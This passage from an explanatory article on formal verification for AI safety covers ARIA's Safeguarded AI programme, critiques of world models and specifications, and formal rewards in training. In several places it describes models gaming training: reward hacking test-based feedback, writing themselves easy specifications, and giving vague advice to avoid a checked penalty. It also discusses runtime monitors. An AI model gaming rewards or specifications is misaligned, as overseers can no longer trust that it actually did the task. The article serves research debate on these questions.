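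Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, wrote in May 2026 that ARIA had moved the £18 million for those models into tools for modelling and verification. The first uses are now in cybersecurity, and she thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a further call for applications closed on 31 October. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

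Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the programme's tools to train models on tasks such as writing a verified firewall. He argues that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than feedback from tests. Ammann still plans to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices, but for now the programme's leading example of a training task comes from software, where formal rewards already work.

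### Does the proof hold in the world?

Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the world may not match those systems. Engineers used a verification tool to check for bugs in the software of NASA's Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. The check did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80% of the risk.

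He expects the gap to be much larger for the most serious AI risks. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesis machine could know that it matches the machine in the proof.

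*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. The robot's designers only have to predict how fast a person could approach, not where the person will walk. For a virus, the paper suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating a whole body. For the buyer's problem, the paper proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

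A model vague enough to be certainly true can make a system useless. In the robot example, if the designers allow for someone sprinting at 6 metres per second, the required distance rises from 1.5 to 4.65 metres, and the robot may hardly move in a busy corridor. In biology, it may not be possible to establish even a loose limit. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the modelling involved is "wildly past the state of the art".

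The reply also relies on a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. The guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor tests whether the model still applies, so one critic of the reply seems mistaken in arguing that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, the backup controller cannot help if the monitor detects the problem too late, for example if weak brakes are first detected as the robot brakes for a person.

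Specifying harm to the rest of the world is harder still. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that meets its specification but triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests. A proof that rules this out would need a model of every system the program might contact. Another critic asks how anyone could put a reliable limit on the ways an AI might exploit human psychology.

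Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to such doubts. First, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false. Second, they argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's own model might be inside a neural network that nobody can audit, in which case a verifier couldn't use it.

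The two sides disagree less about which fields suit the approach. The reply recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and concedes that it is not promising for chatbots.

### Can models write the missing specifications?

Advocates hope AI will take over much of the modelling and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two versions disagree. For the delivery robot, a model might point out the blocked fire exit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn from experience a world model that people can analyse formally. It cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured, but the full design is still a proposal.

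In August 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected little help with modelling and specification until AI was already dangerously capable. Models have improved a lot since then, but the evidence on specifications is still mixed. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the rules for who can use which resources in a cloud system. Language models explained these rules fluently but could not reliably work out what they permitted, even when given their own explanations as the specification.

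The researchers had more success with a tool that helps people review the rules. It calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, and a language model then simplifies the description. If the simplified version is too inaccurate, the tool shows the exact one instead. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of checking a policy change.

Ammann also wants tools that help people review specifications. She writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. This is consistent with much of Dickson's argument about where the difficulty lies, but not with his conclusion that the effort is unlikely to bring benefits soon. In training, people have to review the specification before the model is rewarded for meeting it. Otherwise the model can write itself an easy specification,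 as it can with software.

### Rewards for part of a task

No specification defines what makes an essay good or advice wise, and AWS says that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions. A trainer can still check parts of the work. If a model advises someone to put £1,000 into a savings account at 5% a year and says it will grow to £1,629 in ten years, a checker can confirm the arithmetic, but not that this person should lock the money away for that long.

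Rewarding each formally confirmed calculation would encourage padding, as rewarding each step of a solution does. A better method is to give 0 to any answer with a refuted calculation and have a judge score the others. But a model can then avoid the penalty by giving vague advice with no figures, so the trainer also has to specify which calculations an answer must contain.

Transfer would avoid this problem because the advice would not need a formal version. But a trainer would still have to test whether practice in Lean had improved the advice, and only people or model judges could score the results.
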